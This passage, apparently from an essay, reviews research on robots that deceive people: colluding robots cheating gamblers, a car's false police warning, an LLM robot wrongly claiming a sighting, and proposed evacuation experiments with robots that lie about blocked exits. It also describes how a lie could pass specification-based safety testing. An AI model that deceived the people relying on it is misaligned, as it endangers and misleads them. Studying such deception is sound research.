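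The gambling experiment is strong evidence against a general rule. Of the 24 people whose adviser gave the wrong answer in the last round, 18 talked about the robots' intentions in interviews. Sixteen of them thought the robots had worked together to cheat them, and two thought the adviser had made a mistake. Heimann Saadon and colleagues deliberately didn't ask directly about cheating, so they didn't suggest the idea that way, but they warn that interviewers' expectations can influence what participants say.

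The two results are compatible because the lamps made their supposed motive obvious. After the final round, they turned towards each other and made the same victory movement, and the dealer took the coins. Nico's false announcements gave players less reason to suspect a plan. The false police warning doesn't reveal a motive either, so the explanation that people mistake a machine's lies for faults may fit emergencies better than games. But nobody has traced how often investigators record such lies as faults.

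Doubt that robots can deceive at all seems to have had less effect on research. Esposito and colleagues share the doubt but still study the subject. Participants may be more doubtful than researchers. In an exercise experiment by Katie Winkle and colleagues, most people who compared several robots concluded that none was deceptive, usually on the grounds that robots are machines. People who think this way are unlikely to complain that a robot lied to them, which could reduce the demand for research.

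Engineers could also miss a lie if they test only whether software meets its specification. Suppose a car's specification requires it to announce police whenever it is speeding. The software would always pass that test, even if there were no police. Engineers would catch the false warning only if they compared the announcement with the road. This example shows how a lie could get through a safety process, but it is still an inference that safety engineers generally assume machines are honest. Some standards do address openness. Rosero and colleagues point to IEEE standard 7001, which calls for transparency in autonomous systems.

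### Where robots work and who studies them

Researchers tend to study robots in settings where they expect robots to be used. For *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues chose medical care, the home and retail because companies increasingly use robots there, and to make the scenes seem realistic. By the same reasoning, an evacuation robot that lies would seem far-fetched to most readers.

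This explains the neglect of rescue and evacuation robots better than the neglect of cars. Driver assistance is already common, and drivers rely on it at high speed, but the people who study it mostly ask whether drivers understand the system and can take over in time. Researchers who study deception come largely from social robotics, where the machine has a face or a voice and the usual setting is a clinic, a classroom or a living room, so a talking car is outside the usual work of both groups.

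The subject remains little studied despite military funding. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported the systematic review, *RoboLeaks* and the work of two of the 2026 workshop's organisers. Dangerous, urgent decisions matter to an air force, but the proposed experiment has students play a board game.

Another reason may be that only a few researchers produce most of the relevant work, so one person's change of direction can noticeably slow the subject. Ayanna Howard co-authored both the mock fire study and the driving study. Wagner worked on the mock fire, the hide-and-seek robots and the later evacuation studies, and Arkin worked on the hide-and-seek robots and the method for rescue victims.

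### The pull of language models

Rogers's own publications illustrate such a change. After the 2023 driving experiment, Rogers and colleagues compared people's opinions about robot deception with those generated by language models in 2024. In *Playing Dumb to Get Smart* (2025), listed in the workshop's *Related Work*, Rogers and a different group of colleagues built a language-model agent for university students to teach. The 2025 workshop on robot personas also emphasized robots that use language models to generate their replies. According to RPTU's summary, people overestimate such robots even when told about their limits.

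But interest in language models can't explain why there was so little research earlier. Thirteen of the 16 studies in the review appeared before 2023, and by then researchers had been able to study robots' lies in dangerous situations for more than a decade. At most, the new interest has drawn people away from a subject that few were studying anyway.

A robot that runs on a language model can mislead people without being scripted to, so researchers may encounter deception in studies of something else. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of small talk with a robot, a participant asked whether it was the robot they saw when walking past another building. The robot replied, "Yes, that's likely me." The researchers advise others to obtain ethics approval for possible deception whenever they put a language model in a robot, and to tell participants afterwards that its answers may be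 wrong. An unplanned false answer from a robot in a burning building would be much more serious.

### Experiments that stay within the limits

Researchers can use money to create real losses without physical danger. Suppose participants start a timed search of a building with $20 and lose 5 cents for every second they take, and a robot tells them that the short route is closed. If believing a false report loses them 120 seconds ($6) and checking takes 30 seconds ($1.50), checking becomes worthwhile when more than one report in four is false, as in the earlier evacuation example. Researchers could vary how often the robot's reports are false and see whether people start checking at about that point. Everyone would receive the full $20 afterwards, much as all the gamblers received their chocolate coins. The design would test judgement under time pressure, but not fear.

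To include fear, researchers could stage an emergency in which a robot falsely says that one of two exits is blocked. The lie would be harmless because both exits would be safe and open. The important measurement would come after the drill, when half the participants would learn that the robot had a bad sensor, and the other half that its programmers had made it lie to divide the crowd between the exits. The researchers could build one robot of each kind so that both explanations would be true.

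Participants would then face a second evacuation with the same robot. If 95% of people would follow the faulty robot again but only 80% the dishonest one, the experiment would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible, since the unannounced alarm study had 112 participants. But few people would believe a second surprise alarm in the same building, so the researchers might need to hold the second evacuation in virtual reality or on another day.

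Advance consent would answer part of the ethical objection. Participants in a trial lasting several weeks could agree beforehand that a robot might mislead them once, without being told when or how. This warning could lower their trust in the robots. To measure that effect, a comparison group could receive the same warning but meet only robots that did not deceive them.

Researchers could also use training that already simulates danger. Firefighters practise in smoke-filled buildings with instructors beside them. In one drill out of many, a robot could falsely report a blocked staircase while the instructor knew the truth and could step in. The trainees would be under real pressure and would care about doing well. They would also know more about fires than the public, so researchers would learn little about office workers. The instructors would have to explain the lie promptly, or the trainees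 might ignore a robot's accurate warning at a real fire.

The last approach doesn't require anyone to lie. Cars already give false alarms, and some record what their sensors detected at the time. With the owners' permission, researchers could find false warnings in these records and measure how hard drivers braked, how soon they recovered and whether they obeyed the next warning. The drivers would have been in real traffic, facing consequences that no experimenter had created. Researchers could then tell them what had caused the false alarm and ask what they had assumed. But most of the false alarms would be faults rather than deliberate deception, and the manufacturer would have to hand over the records.
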